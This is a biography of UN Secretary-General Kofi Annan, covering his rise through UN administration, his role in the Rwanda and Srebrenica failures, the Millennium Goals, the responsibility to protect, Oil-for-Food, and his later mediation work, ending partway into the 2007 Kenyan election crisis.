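# Kofi Annan: A Professional Biography

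## Education and UN career up to 1996

Kofi Annan (1938–2018) was a Ghanaian diplomat who served as the seventh Secretary-General of the United Nations, from January 1997 to December 2006, and shared the 2001 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. He had spent almost his whole career on the UN staff and was the first Secretary-General to rise from it. After leaving office he mediated in Kenya and Syria, set up a foundation in Switzerland and chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela had brought together. In the last year of his life he convened a commission on elections in the digital age. Any account of him must also address the 1994 genocide in Rwanda and the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia, which both took place while he ran UN peacekeeping.

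The UN Security Council, a body of 15 states, can authorise force and sanctions, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions. When the Council sends peacekeepers, it passes a resolution that sets the mission's mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. The Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, then plans the mission, asks governments to lend soldiers (the UN has no army) and instructs the commander in the field. A commander who wants to do something new asks the Secretariat whether the mandate allows it, but only the Council can widen the mandate. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, approves the budget and appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation.

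### An administrator's career

Annan came from Kumasi, in the British colony of the Gold Coast. Both his grandfathers were chiefs, and his father was an executive in a British company. He attended Mfantsipim, a Methodist boarding school in Cape Coast, from 1954 to 1957, the year the colony became independent as Ghana. He began a degree in economics at Kumasi's college of science and technology and finished it in 1961 at Macalester College in Minnesota, which he attended on a Ford Foundation grant. He then did a year of graduate study in Geneva, and in 1971–72 he took a master's degree in management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

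Annan joined the UN in 1962 as an administrative and budget officer at the World Health Organization in Geneva. The UN's official biography, *Kofi A. Annan*, lists later postings with the Economic Commission for Africa in Addis Ababa, a peacekeeping force in Ismailia, Egypt, and the UN refugee agency in Geneva, where he became head of personnel in 1980. He left the UN once, from 1974 to 1976, to manage Ghana's state tourism company. In 1983 he moved to headquarters in New York as a director of administrative services. He ran human resources from 1987 and the budget from 1990. That year, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, he negotiated the departure from Iraq of more than 900 international staff and other foreigners. He later led the first talks with Baghdad on selling oil to pay for relief.

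Annan's route to becoming Secretary-General was unusual. All six of his predecessors had made their names in national governments or diplomatic services. Annan had no political base at home, but he had thirty years' knowledge of how the UN hired, paid and moved its people. Michael Ignatieff, reviewing Annan's memoir in The New York Review of Books in 2012, pointed out that personnel and budgeting were notorious for nepotism and mismanagement, and thought that rising through them had taken "a polite but ruthless care of his own reputation".

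Annan joined the new Department of Peacekeeping Operations in 1992 as deputy to Marrack Goulding and replaced him as Under-Secretary-General in March 1993. American officials had pressed for the change because they thought Annan more flexible about what peacekeepers might do in Somalia. At the height of his tenure, the department was responsible for nearly 70,000 people in the field. Biographies differ on when he became head of peacekeeping. The Nobel Prize's *Kofi Annan*, a short biography from the time of the award, covers both posts in a single entry dated March 1992 to December 1996.

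### The warning from Rwanda

In August 1993 Rwanda's government, dominated by politicians from the Hutu majority, signed a peace agreement in Arusha, Tanzania, with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement drawn mainly from the Tutsi minority. The two sides asked for an international force whose tasks would include finding arms caches and recovering weapons from civilians.

The fullest official account of what the UN did next is the December 1999 report of an independent United Nations inquiry. Annan, by then Secretary-General, had appointed its three members: Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister; Han Sung-Joo, a former South Korean foreign minister; and Rufus Kupolati, a retired Nigerian general. They had free access to UN archives but saw no national government papers. Annan's role in choosing the people who would judge his own conduct invites suspicion, but they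 criticized him harshly on several points.

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the planning visit, estimated that the UN force for Rwanda needed 4,500 troops. The United States suggested a symbolic 100, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for 2,548 and proposed that they help to recover arms. The Security Council set up the mission, UNAMIR, on 5 October 1993, two days after the start of a battle in Mogadishu that killed 18 American soldiers. American amendments had weakened the mandate, which left out arms recovery. UNAMIR would instead contribute to the security of Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties". The later dispute centred on that phrase.

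Dallaire took command of the mission. His *outgoing code cable* to New York (Dallaire, 1994) is dated 11 January 1994 but arrived on the evening of the 10th because of the time difference. In it, he reported what his officers had heard from an informant who trained recruits for the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The informant said the militia had trained 1,700 men in army camps and scattered them through Kigali in groups of 40. He had orders to register every Tutsi in the city, suspected that the purpose was extermination, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to provoke Belgian peacekeepers and kill some of them so that Belgium would pull out. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected him and his family.

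Dallaire wrote that he intended to carry out the raid within 36 hours, and he asked for guidance only on protecting the informant. He also admitted that it might be a trap.

He had addressed the cable to Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser. Baril shared it with Annan, Annan's deputy Iqbal Riza, and Hedi Annabi, head of the department's Africa section. A copy went to Boutros-Ghali's office, but he told the inquiry that nobody showed it to him until later. UN headquarters replied the same evening, urging caution and forbidding reconnaissance or any other action until it sent clear guidance. Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, the former Cameroonian foreign minister who headed the mission, answered that the informant had only 24 to 48 hours before he had to hand out the arms, and that Rwanda's prime minister-designate trusted the informant completely.

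In its second reply, headquarters ruled that the raid clearly went beyond UNAMIR's mandate. It told Dallaire and Booh Booh to see President Juvénal Habyarimana, assume that he knew nothing of the militia's activities, and insist that he stop them and report back within 48 hours. They were to tell the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States first. Headquarters wrote that the overriding concern was to avoid "a course of action that might lead to the use of force".

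Accounts of who signed these orders conflict. The Independent's *UN pilloried for failure over Rwanda genocide* reported in 1999 that Annan did. The National Security Archive (2014), a Washington research institute that published many of the documents, says the first reply bears Annan's signature but concludes from its markings that Riza drafted it. The inquiry, which worked from the UN's own files, recorded that both cables came from Annan and were signed by Riza. Either way, they went out in Annan's name, and he headed the department.

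Habyarimana denied all knowledge, promised to investigate and never reported back. Booh Booh heard that the president of the ruling party had reacted by ordering weapons to be handed out faster. Meanwhile, according to the National Security Archive, the informant showed a peacekeeper about 50 rifles at the party's headquarters and took UNAMIR officers to three more sites the next evening. Nobody offered him asylum. He disappeared in February and joined the RPF. Booh Booh and Dallaire asked again in February for permission to act against confirmed caches. UN headquarters limited them to monitoring, and Annan replied that public security was a matter for the Rwandan authorities.

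On 6 April attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and the killing began within hours. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day, much as the informant had said the militia planned to do. Belgium withdrew its battalion and lobbied for the whole mission to leave. On 18 April Annan's department told the mission that it planned to raise total withdrawal with the Council; Dallaire objected and asked to keep 250 men. The Secretariat then added a third option, reinforcement, but on 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut UNAMIR to about 270. It reversed itself on 17 May and authorised 5,500 troops. By 25 July UNAMIR had 550 troops, the RPF had already won the war, and about 800,000 people had died.

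### What the inquiry found

The inquiry did not fault the Secretariat for refusing the raid, or Annan and Riza for how they read the mandate, because the Council had deliberately weakened the provisions on arms. It criticised Annan and Riza for neither briefing Boutros-Ghali nor informing the Council, though they understood that the cable was significant. It also found it "incomprehensible" that nobody kept up the pressure on Habyarimana. If headquarters believed that the mandate ruled out raids on arms caches, the inquiry concluded, it should have told the Council that this was a dangerous weakness. The inquiry found no evidence that it had. This finding is the hardest for Annan's defenders to answer, because it assumes that he was right about the mandate.

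The inquiry also criticised Dallaire for sending the cable only to Baril. But it found that the overriding failure was a lack of resources and will, and attributed much of that to member states. It blamed the Council for the narrow mandate, found the troop cut of 21 April difficult to justify, and called some governments' reluctance to use the word genocide deplorable. At the press conference, summarised in the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), a journalist asked whether Annan had been negligent. Carlsson answered that his team's task was to find out what had happened, not to enforce accountability.

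Later evidence has made the informant look less reliable than he did in 1999. The international tribunal for Rwanda confirmed that the army had trained and armed the militia, but its judges were not convinced that the purpose at that stage was extermination, since the army was also preparing for renewed war with the RPF. This makes the caution of UN headquarters in the first 24 hours easier to understand, but it does less to explain the caution of the following weeks, when UNAMIR had seen some of the weapons itself.

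### Dallaire's charge and Annan's changing account

Dallaire told the tribunal in January 2004 that he had "clear orders" not to carry out deterrent operations that could have prevented the slaughter (The Washington Times, 2004). He had argued in 1994 that the Arusha agreement gave him authority to collect illegal weapons, but the Council had declined to include that clause in his mandate.

Dallaire's account of the rules for using force is better supported. In November 1993 he sent New York draft rules that would have allowed UNAMIR to use all available means against crimes such as executions, and he never received a formal answer. Riza later said in an interview that Dallaire had broad authority to fire to save lives. Human Rights Watch objected that this was not the official position at the time, and the inquiry's chronology supports the objection. It records that on the morning of 7 April,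 Riza confirmed to Dallaire that UNAMIR was not to fire until fired upon. Rwanda's prime minister was in hiding at the time, and soldiers found and shot her that morning.

Annan defended himself at length in a February 2004 interview for Frontline's *Ghosts of Rwanda*. He said that Riza had handled the cable while he was also occupied with Yugoslavia. Telling the president and the ambassadors was meant as a deterrent, he said, because plotters sometimes stop when they know others are watching. He saw no alternative, believing that after Somalia the Council would not have sent reinforcements and that losing a few peacekeepers might have ended the mission. Events supported his view about reinforcements. He approached about 80 governments for troops and got almost nothing, even after the killing had become public.

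In a Council debate summarised by the United Nations (2000), the Dutch representative, Peter van Walsum, distinguished between whether the Council would have acted in January 1994 and whether it should have been informed. Rwanda held a Council seat that year, which complicated matters, but he thought the other 14 members should have been told without delay. Secrecy is a weak excuse for not telling them, because headquarters had already sent the information to Rwanda's president.

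Annan's public account shifted over the years. In May 1998, after Philip Gourevitch described the cable in *The New Yorker*, Annan called it "an old story". According to The New York Times' *UN Chief Denies New Rwanda Charges* (1998), he said that political will had been missing, not information. Three days later, he told Rwanda's parliament that the world had failed Rwanda and must repent (United Nations, 1998). He also spoke of signs "which then were not recognized", which is in tension with his earlier claim that information was not the problem. In the same speech, he described the genocide as a horror that "came from within". According to a Reuters report archived by Global Policy Forum, Rwandan leaders boycotted an event in protest at what the president's spokesman called the arrogance of the speech.

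When the inquiry reported in December 1999, Annan accepted its conclusions, including those on Secretariat officials, "of whom I myself was one" (ReliefWeb, *Voicing "deep remorse" over UN's failure to halt Rwanda genocide, Kofi Annan*). He went further at a memorial conference in March 2004, saying that he had believed he was doing his best but realised afterwards that there was "more that I could and should have done" to raise the alarm (United Nations, *Rwanda Genocide 'Must Leave Us Always with a Sense of Bitter Regret'*, 2004).

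His 2012 memoir, *Interventions*, written with his former aide Nader Mousavizadeh, prints the cable in full and returns to the defence. Annan wrote that the proposed raid had looked like a repeat of Mogadishu with a far weaker force, and that UNAMIR had gone in "a deliberately weak and vulnerable form" so that both sides would trust it. Ignatieff found the book candid and that admission astonishing. Lynch (2012), in *The Washington Post*, thought Annan was right to blame the great powers but played down the consequences of his own decisions. *Annan memoir treads cautiously on Rwanda genocide, ICC cases* (2012), a review in The EastAfrican, described the chapter as self-justification and complained that Annan had never apologised. That complaint overlooks his statements of 1999 and 2004, though he admitted fault more readily in those speeches than in the book as the reviewers described it.

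### Srebrenica and the air strikes of 1995

In Bosnia, Annan's department again lacked the means to keep the UN's promises. In 1993 the Council declared Srebrenica and five other besieged places "safe areas" for civilians. According to Ignatieff, Annan told the Council that protecting them would take an additional 32,000 troops. The Council authorised 7,600. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which a lightly armed Dutch battalion was guarding, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

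The General Assembly asked for a report on Srebrenica, and Annan delivered it as Secretary-General in November 1999, a month before the Rwanda inquiry reported. He conceded that the UN had failed Srebrenica through error, misjudgement and an inability to recognise the evil it faced. He wrote that the Secretariat and the commanders had insisted on staying impartial while one side was carrying out mass murder, and had been too reluctant to call in air power. Governments had offered peacekeepers and relief supplies instead of deciding to fight. His main lesson was that states must respond to a systematic attempt to expel or murder a people with all necessary means. He had already made this case for intervention to the General Assembly that September. In a 2012 interview that Ignatieff cites, Annan admitted that he should have protested publicly about the safe areas at the time, and blamed the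 Secretariat's "archaic" idea of public relations.

Under the "dual key" arrangement, NATO aircraft could strike Bosnian Serb positions only if both NATO and UN officials approved, and the UN officials often refused. On 28 August 1995 a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed 43 people. The next day, while Boutros-Ghali was unreachable on a flight, Annan instructed UN officials to give up their veto temporarily. NATO began a bombing campaign within hours. The bombing, together with a Croatian and Bosnian ground offensive, helped bring the Serb side to the peace talks at Dayton, Ohio, that November.

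Annan took a risk here that he had not taken over Rwanda, but his position was much stronger. The United States wanted to act in August 1995 and needed only the UN's consent, whereas no major power had wanted to act in January 1994. Annan then served as the Secretary-General's special representative in the former Yugoslavia until March 1996, while the UN handed over its military role to a NATO-led force.

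### The selection of 1996

Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who negotiated the Dayton agreement, later wrote that Annan's "gutsy performance" over the air strikes had convinced Washington that he would make a good Secretary-General. By then the Clinton administration wanted to be rid of Boutros-Ghali, with whom it had quarrelled over Bosnia and UN reform. In November 1996 Boutros-Ghali stood unopposed for a second term and won 14 of the 15 votes in the Security Council, but the United States vetoed him. He suspended his candidacy after further deadlock, and he remains the only Secretary-General the Council has refused a second term.

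Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian, had lost his bid for a second term, and African governments held that the continent was still owed that term, so the Security Council turned to other African candidates. In the first round Annan led Amara Essy, the foreign minister of Côte d'Ivoire, by one vote. France, which favoured a candidate from French-speaking Africa, vetoed Annan four times before it abstained. The Council recommended him on 13 December 1996. The General Assembly appointed him four days later, and he took office on 1 January 1997.

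## Secretary-General, 1997 to 2006

Annan began by reorganising the administration. In two reports of March and July 1997, he set up a cabinet of senior managers, proposed cutting a tenth of the Secretariat's posts, and asked for a deputy. Louise Fréchette, a Canadian official, became the first Deputy Secretary-General in March 1998. Annan also wanted the UN's agencies to work together in each country, and he proposed a summit of national leaders for 2000.

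Most of Annan's larger aims needed money or soldiers, and he controlled neither. He could publish reports, convene meetings and ask governments for support. He used those powers more than earlier secretaries-general had, and with more success on poverty and disease than on war.

### The development goals, the Global Fund and the Global Compact

In April 2000 Annan issued *We the Peoples*, known as the Millennium Report, in which he asked governments to act on poverty, schooling, HIV/AIDS, the environment and violence. According to the Nobel Prize biography, it formed the basis of the Millennium Declaration, which national leaders adopted that September. In 2001 the Secretariat turned the declaration's promises on development into eight Millennium Development Goals with numerical targets, most of them due by 2015. The best known target was to halve the share of people living in extreme poverty.

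Governments had already promised at a 1995 summit in Copenhagen to halve poverty by 2015. Annan's staff added a short list of targets that anyone could check. At the 2005 World Summit, governments pledged an additional $50 billion a year to fight poverty, according to the United Nations. The world met the poverty target early but missed those on child and maternal deaths. China's growth accounts for much of the fall in poverty, so it is hard to say how much the targets achieved.

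Annan called HIV/AIDS his personal priority. In April 2001 he proposed a global fund against the disease and said $7 billion to $10 billion a year was needed. By the end of the year the fund had attracted about $1.5 billion in pledges and contributions. It opened in Geneva in January 2002 as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. It is independent of the UN, and donors, recipient governments, charities and companies all have seats on its board. It gives grants to national programmes and has become one of the largest funders of treatment for the three diseases.

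Annan proposed the Global Compact to business leaders at Davos, Switzerland, in January 1999, asking companies to respect standards on human rights, employment and the environment. Companies that join report on their own progress, and nobody inspects them. The United Nations describes the Compact as the world's largest effort to promote corporate social responsibility, a claim about the size of its membership. Critics complained from the start that companies were benefiting from the UN's good name while doing little in return.

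### Two concepts of sovereignty

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. NATO governments did not ask the Security Council to authorize the bombing, because they expected Russia and China to veto it. On 7 April Annan told the UN Commission on Human Rights that protecting human rights must "take precedence over concerns of state sovereignty", as Miller (1999) reported in *When Sovereignty Isn't Sacrosanct*. In September he developed this argument in an article for *The Economist* and, two days later, in a speech to the General Assembly.

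In *Two concepts of sovereignty*, Annan (1999) distinguished the sovereignty of states from that of individuals. He wrote that states exist to serve their peoples, and he defined individual sovereignty as the fundamental freedom of each person, which the UN Charter and later treaties recognise. He read the Charter as meant to protect human beings, "not to protect those who abuse them". On this reading, a government that murders its own people cannot invoke the Charter to prevent outside intervention.

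That leaves open who may intervene, and on whose authority. Annan asked those who opposed any force without the Council's approval whether a coalition ready to defend Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994 should have stood by if the Council had refused or delayed approval. He asked those who welcomed the Kosovo war whether it might set a dangerous precedent, since there were no agreed criteria for who could invoke that precedent or when.

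Annan answered neither question, and told the Assembly in the speech that he would not propose specific criteria. He argued instead that intervention included many steps short of war, that governments should define their national interests more broadly, and that the Council had to be able to act or others would take its place. He also wanted governments to commit as much to the peace afterwards as to the fighting. He was blunter in the article, where he complained that the Council had authorised a force for East Timor only after Indonesia invited it, when hundreds and probably thousands of people were already dead. In the speech he praised the Council's "prompt and effective action" there, though he added that far too many had died.

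Intervention became the main topic of that autumn's general debate. The first serious reply came the same morning from Abdelaziz Bouteflika, president of Algeria and chairman of the Organization of African Unity (United Nations, *General Assembly Official Records, Fifty-fourth Session, 4th plenary meeting*, 1999). Bouteflika called sovereignty "our final defence against the rules of an unjust world" and noted that African states had no active part in the Council's decisions. He asked whether interference would be valid only in weak states or in all states, and insisted that it needed the consent of the state concerned. Brazil's foreign minister, Luiz Felipe Lampreia, had already asked why the world mobilised for some crises and neglected others, such as Angola's civil war. On the American right, *Kofi's Rule*, in The National Interest, predicted that the doctrine would be incompatible with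 the independence of most African states.

Annan also had supporters. Sweden's representative said that governments must not use sovereignty to hide abuses. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Just Intervention?* noted that Annan wanted the Security Council to approve any collective invasion, while President Bill Clinton went further and held that groups of states could act without a UN mandate.

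Bouteflika's requirement of consent fails in the worst cases, where the government is doing the killing. Algeria was also emerging from a decade of internal war and had its own reasons to fear scrutiny. But nobody has found a good answer to his question about weak states. The veto shields the five permanent members and their allies, so a rule that works through the Council will bind only countries without that protection.

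### The responsibility to protect

Canada sponsored the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to try to break the deadlock. The commission, chaired by a former Australian foreign minister and an Algerian diplomat, published *The Responsibility to Protect* in 2001. The report started from every state's duty to protect its own population, rather than from the question of when outsiders have a right to intervene. If a state fails in that duty, the responsibility passes to other states. Annan told a seminar in New York that the title embodied the idea he had put forward in 1999, according to UN News' *Annan backs new report calling for protection of civilians in armed conflict*.

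The commission also set out the criteria for using force that Annan had declined to give. It required a threat of large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, a proper intention, the exhaustion of other means, proportionate action and a reasonable prospect of success. It asked the permanent members of the Security Council not to use their vetoes in such cases unless their vital interests were at stake. The commission preferred that the Council authorize any intervention, but warned that if the Council failed to act, others might intervene without its approval.

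A panel Annan appointed endorsed the principle in 2004. Annan (2005) asked governments to embrace it in his March 2005 report on UN reform, *In larger freedom*. If national authorities were "unwilling or unable" to protect their citizens, he wrote, other states should use diplomatic and humanitarian methods, and the Council might then decide on enforcement. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* points out that neither he nor the panel claimed any basis for using force without the Council. So by 2005, Annan could not offer the coalition in his Rwanda example any authority to act if the Council turned it down.

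National leaders adopted the principle by consensus at the World Summit that September. In paragraph 138 of the summit text, reproduced by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, each state accepts responsibility for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and for preventing their incitement. In paragraph 139, governments say they are prepared to act together through the Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their populations.

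That test is harder to meet than Annan's "unwilling or unable". Governments also left out the commission's criteria for force and its request for restraint in using the veto. They did not oblige the Council to act, and a summit declaration is not a treaty. According to *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect*, governments could agree because the wording took account of worries about sovereignty in both rich and poor countries. The Council reaffirmed both paragraphs in April 2006. The agreement gave people at risk a standard to hold their governments to, but any of the Council's five permanent members could still veto action to protect them.

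### Re-election and the Nobel Peace Prize

When Annan sought a second term in 2001, Africa had already held the office for two terms, one under Boutros-Ghali and one under Annan, and Asian governments could reasonably have claimed the next. They agreed instead to support Annan in return for African support for an Asian candidate in 2006. The Security Council recommended him on 27 June, and the General Assembly reappointed him two days later, six months before his first term ended.

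That October the Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the Peace Prize equally between Annan and the UN, for their work for a better organised and more peaceful world. It credited Annan with bringing new life to the organisation, making better use of its modest resources, stressing human rights alongside its older duty to keep the peace, and taking on HIV/AIDS and terrorism. It also praised him for making clear that governments could not use sovereignty to conceal their violations. Annan had made that argument in 1999, and governments did not accept any version of it until 2005.

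### Iraq

In early 1998 Saddam Hussein's government was refusing to let UN weapons inspectors into presidential sites, and the United States and Britain were preparing to bomb Iraq. Annan flew to Baghdad in February and obtained a written agreement on access, his one notable success in Iraq. The United Nations credits the visit with helping to avoid imminent hostilities. Cooperation broke down again within months, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December.

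Annan urged the United States and Britain not to go to war in Iraq without the Security Council's support and warned that doing so would breach the UN Charter. They failed to get the votes for a new resolution and invaded anyway in March 2003. In August, a truck bomb at the UN's Baghdad headquarters killed 22 people, including Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the Brazilian whom Annan had sent as his envoy.

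Pressed by a BBC interviewer in September 2004, Annan said that the invasion of Iraq was illegal under the UN Charter. The American, British and Australian governments disagreed, saying that earlier Council resolutions had authorised it. His critics in Washington also resented the timing, less than two months before a presidential election. His position was consistent with the second question he had raised in 1999, about interventions setting precedents without clear criteria for who could invoke them. It was stricter than his position on Kosovo, where the Council had not authorised war either, but where mass expulsions were under way.

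### What Oil-for-Food did

The Oil-for-Food inquiry came at this low point in his relations with Washington. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council banned almost all trade with it, and ordinary Iraqis went short of food and medicine. The Oil-for-Food Programme, which Baghdad accepted in May 1996, let Iraq sell oil through UN-controlled accounts and spend the proceeds on essentials. Iraq sold more than $64 billion of oil and bought nearly $37 billion of food, medicine and equipment before the programme ended in 2003.

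Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers, and it used that right to demand surcharges from oil buyers and kickbacks from suppliers. A sanctions committee of diplomats, one from each Council member, approved most transactions, while an office in the Secretariat under Benon Sevan, a longtime UN official, ran the programme from day to day. Sevan's office was supposed to catch inflated prices, but it did not expand its team of customs experts to match the growth in contracts from hundreds to 4,000.

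In April 2004, as allegations multiplied, Annan appointed an Independent Inquiry Committee with the Council's backing. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led it with the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swiss law professor Mark Pieth. The committee's main report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), estimated Iraq's illicit income from 1997 to 2003 at $10.2 billion. Of this, $8.4 billion came from smuggling outside the programme. UN inspectors had no power to stop the smuggling, and member states tolerated it. The committee also found that the programme had maintained minimal standards of nutrition and health and helped keep Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

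### Cotecna and Kojo Annan

The accusation that involved Annan personally concerned Cotecna, a Swiss company that inspected humanitarian goods entering Iraq. Cotecna had hired his son Kojo in 1995 and kept him on as a consultant in 1998, and Annan knew that Kojo worked there. In November 1998 the company bid for the inspection contract at $499 per inspector per day, while Lloyd's Register was charging $770. Its total price was $1 million below any rival's, and it won the contract in December.

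The following month *The Sunday Telegraph* in London asked about the connection. Annan telephoned his son, who told him that he had left Cotecna and had nothing to do with the contract. Annan also asked Iqbal Riza, his deputy in the Rwanda years and now his chief of staff, to look into the matter. Riza passed the request to Joseph Connor, the head of management. Connor reported the same day that Cotecna had offered the lowest price and that the officials responsible had not known about Kojo, and Annan did not pursue the matter further.

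Cotecna went on paying Kojo until February 2004. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Second Interim Report* (March 2005) traced monthly payments of $2,500 that the company had hidden by routing them through other firms. The committee concluded that Kojo had deceived his father. It found no evidence that Annan had influenced the award, and said the evidence was "not reasonably sufficient" to show that he had known about the bid. Kojo had arranged a private meeting between Annan and Cotecna's chairman, Elie Massey, in September 1998. Annan and Massey both said they had discussed a lottery to raise money for the UN.

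The committee judged the one-day inquiry inadequate. It found that Annan should have sent the matter to the UN's internal investigators or its lawyers, and that Cotecna would probably not have kept the contract if he had. UN officials had also overlooked a Swiss criminal investigation of Cotecna's chief executive over alleged payments to secure a contract in Pakistan.

Annan announced that the inquiry had "cleared me of any wrongdoing". When a reporter asked whether he should step down, he said, "Hell, no." Volcker corrected him that evening in PBS's *Former Fed. Chairman Volcker Discusses U.N. Oil-for-Food Scandal Report*, saying that the committee had cleared Annan of intervening in the contract but not cleared his conduct after the press reports.

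### Calls for resignation

RFE/RL (2005) reported that Norm Coleman, the Republican senator who led one of the American investigations, had repeated his call for Annan to resign, while the State Department reaffirmed its support for him. The fullest case against Annan came from Nile Gardiner of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, who quoted Pieth as saying, "We did not exonerate Kofi Annan." Gardiner's *The Volcker Interim Report on Kofi Annan* (2005) concentrated on Riza, who had let his secretary shred three years of his office files between April and December 2004, after he had told UN agencies to preserve their records. Gardiner thought it hardly surprising that Volcker found little evidence of influence. He also pointed out that Annan had at first denied meeting Massey before the award and corrected himself only after investigators found records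 of the meetings on his assistant's computer.

Some of the committee's own staff also suspected that it had been lenient. Two investigators left in April 2005, and one of them, Robert Parton, said he had resigned on principle.

Riza replied that the papers were spare copies. Volcker accepted that many probably were, but said nobody could guarantee that all were. The shredding weakens any conclusion that rests on an absence of documents. But the critics produced no evidence that Annan had intervened, and the award has an ordinary explanation, since UN rules generally required officials to choose the lowest acceptable bidder. Their criticism of his lack of curiosity in January 1999 was stronger.

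New evidence bearing on the finding emerged that summer. In a December 1998 memorandum, a Cotecna executive had described "discussions" about the bid with "the SG and his entourage". He later disowned the account, and no witness supported it. Telephone records showed that Kojo had called the UN's procurement department during the bidding, but not what he had told his father. In September 2005 the committee upheld its earlier findings.

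### The verdict on management

The September report damaged Annan more over his management than over Cotecna. The inquiry committee had found that Sevan profited from oil allocations Iraq granted him, and it now asked who had been supervising him. Annan said that Sevan "worked" for the Council's sanctions committee. Fréchette, to whom Sevan formally reported, denied that she had been responsible for overseeing him. The inquiry committee rejected both answers. Annan had appointed Sevan and could have removed him, and he had given Fréchette the job of overseeing him without making that responsibility clear or checking that she carried it out.

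Annan, Fréchette and Riza all knew about the kickbacks by early 2001, though Sevan kept the most detailed evidence from them. Annan did not mention the scheme in any of his regular reports to the Council. He recalled raising it informally with Council members but conceded in hindsight that he should have reported it. The Rwanda inquiry had criticised him for a similar failure six years earlier. The committee concluded that his and Fréchette's management "fell short of the standards" the UN should maintain.

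The committee also offered a partial excuse. The Council had designed the programme badly and kept some control for itself, so nobody was clearly in command. The committee wrote that governments had never chosen a Secretary-General for his administrative skills or given him the means to manage. This excuse is less fair when applied to Annan than to other Secretaries-General, because he had run the UN's personnel and budget departments and knew their weaknesses at first hand.

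Annan had claimed vindication before, but this time he told the Council, "The report is critical of me personally, and I accept its criticism," according to Dawn. He again refused to resign. The committee had recommended a chief operating officer and an independent board to oversee auditing. Annan introduced wider financial disclosure and protection for whistleblowers, but governments never created the post of chief operating officer.

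### The Security Council

Annan had hoped for a larger reform in 2005. At that year's World Summit, governments agreed to create a Peacebuilding Commission, which would help countries emerging from war, and a Human Rights Council, which would replace the discredited Commission on Human Rights, but they did not agree to enlarge the Security Council. Its permanent members were still the main victors of the Second World War.

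Namibia's president, Sam Nujoma, had already called for a Security Council of at least 26 members, with two permanent African seats, in the 1999 debate on intervention. In *In larger freedom*, Annan asked governments to settle the question before the summit and put forward two plans, each for a Council of 24. One would have added six permanent seats without a veto, and the other eight seats with renewable four-year terms but no new permanent seats.

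Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned together for permanent seats on the Security Council, and regional rivals such as Italy and Pakistan organised against them. African governments insisted that new permanent members also have the veto. China opposed Japan's bid, and the United States opposed the four countries' plan. Any change required approval by two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of all member states, including all five permanent members. The plans never came to a vote, and the Council still had 15 members when Annan left office on 31 December 2006.

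## Mediation, the Kofi Annan Foundation and The Elders, from 2007

After leaving the UN, Annan settled in Geneva and in 2007 set up the Kofi Annan Foundation, a non-profit body under Swiss law. According to an early statement of purpose printed in the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *The Prisoner of Peace* (2009), the foundation was meant to support Annan's own efforts to lead on "critical global issues", particularly building peace and sharing the benefits of globalisation more fairly. It was small and depended on Annan's reputation and contacts.

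Through the Foundation, Annan mainly talked privately to political leaders, brought experts and former politicians together in panels and commissions, and advised governments, including on elections. As a Swiss foundation, it had no shareholders or members. Annan chaired its governing board, and an executive director ran the daily work. By 2016 the executive director was Alan Doss, a former head of UN peacekeeping missions. Governments and private donors funded the Foundation. This arrangement gave Annan more freedom than he had as Secretary-General, but he could mediate only where somebody with authority asked him to.

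He also chaired the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which tries to raise small farmers' harvests, and the Africa Progress Panel, which reported on the continent's development.

### The Elders

Nelson Mandela announced the formation of The Elders in Johannesburg on 18 July 2007, his 89th birthday. The businessman Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel had started the initiative. The members are former presidents, diplomats and campaigners who no longer hold public office, and donors pay for a small staff in London. Annan was a founding member. He succeeded Archbishop Desmond Tutu as chair in May 2013 and held the post until he died.

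The Elders rely on their members' access to people in power, which governments can refuse. In November 2008 Zimbabwe denied entry to Annan, the former American president Jimmy Carter and Graça Machel, Mandela's wife, who wanted to see the country's humanitarian crisis for themselves. Iran accepted a visit in January 2014, when Annan led a delegation to Tehran.

In February 2015 The Elders took up two problems Annan had faced in office. They asked the Security Council's permanent members not to veto action against mass atrocities without publicly proposing an alternative. They also wanted each Secretary-General to serve a single seven-year term, so that he or she would not need to please those members to be reappointed.

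### Kenya: the disputed election and the single mediation

Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007. The main candidates for president were the incumbent, Mwai Kibaki of the Party of National Unity (PNU), and Raila Odinga of the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM). According to the African Union's *Information Note on the Situation in Kenya* (2008), most observers considered the election free and fair until the counting and tallying. On 30 December the electoral commission declared Kibaki the winner by 230,000 votes, and he took the oath immediately. In the parliamentary vote, the PNU won 43 seats to the ODM's 99.

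The violence was largely spontaneous at first, but groups on all sides then organised it, increasingly along ethnic lines. By March it had killed more than 1,000 people and driven over 300,000 from their homes. Later estimates put the dead at over 1,100 and the displaced at up to 600,000.

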